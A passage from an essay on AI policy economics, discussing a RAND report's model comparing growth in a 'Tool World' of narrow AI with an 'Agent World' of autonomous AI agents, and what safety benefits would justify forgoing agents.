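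The two worlds also don't correspond to narrow and general AI. The RAND report describes Tool World as a world of narrow, specialised systems, but a self-driving lorry is narrow and still replaces a driver, so Tool World would exclude it. Aguirre's rules would allow it, and a country that followed them could automate many jobs with separate narrow systems and would probably give up less growth than in the model. He thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by avoiding general AI, though he accepts that some medical advances would come later and that this would be a real loss.

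The largest gains in the model come from automating research almost completely. Growth improved only slightly when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but when they made up 90% or more, Agent World was growing at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045. If this is right, companies would have the strongest incentive to remove people from research, the process that rules against a research loop are meant to protect. Automating half of research as a compromise would achieve little of the gain, so it would do little to reduce that incentive.

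Sytsma assumes that developers have solved safety and control, and that the economy adjusts without mass unemployment or unrest. The model therefore measures the incentive to build agents, not the net benefit. The RAND report calculates that Tool World's other advantages, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's output to make the two worlds equally attractive, depending on how much society dislikes risk.

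That is a low threshold if the danger is existential. Suppose people would consider a catastrophe as bad as losing 100 years of output, a modest figure. Tool World would then be the better choice if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. But the calculation stops in 2045, and if the difference in growth continued afterwards, the threshold would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times one year's output.

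The model also implies that if agents become able to multiply a year earlier, the gain is worth about 60% of a year's output in the median case, or roughly 5% for each month. These figures are for a single economy without rivals. A country that kept to tools while another built agents would give up the growth and still face much of the danger, so the temptation to break an agreement could be greater than the RAND figures imply.
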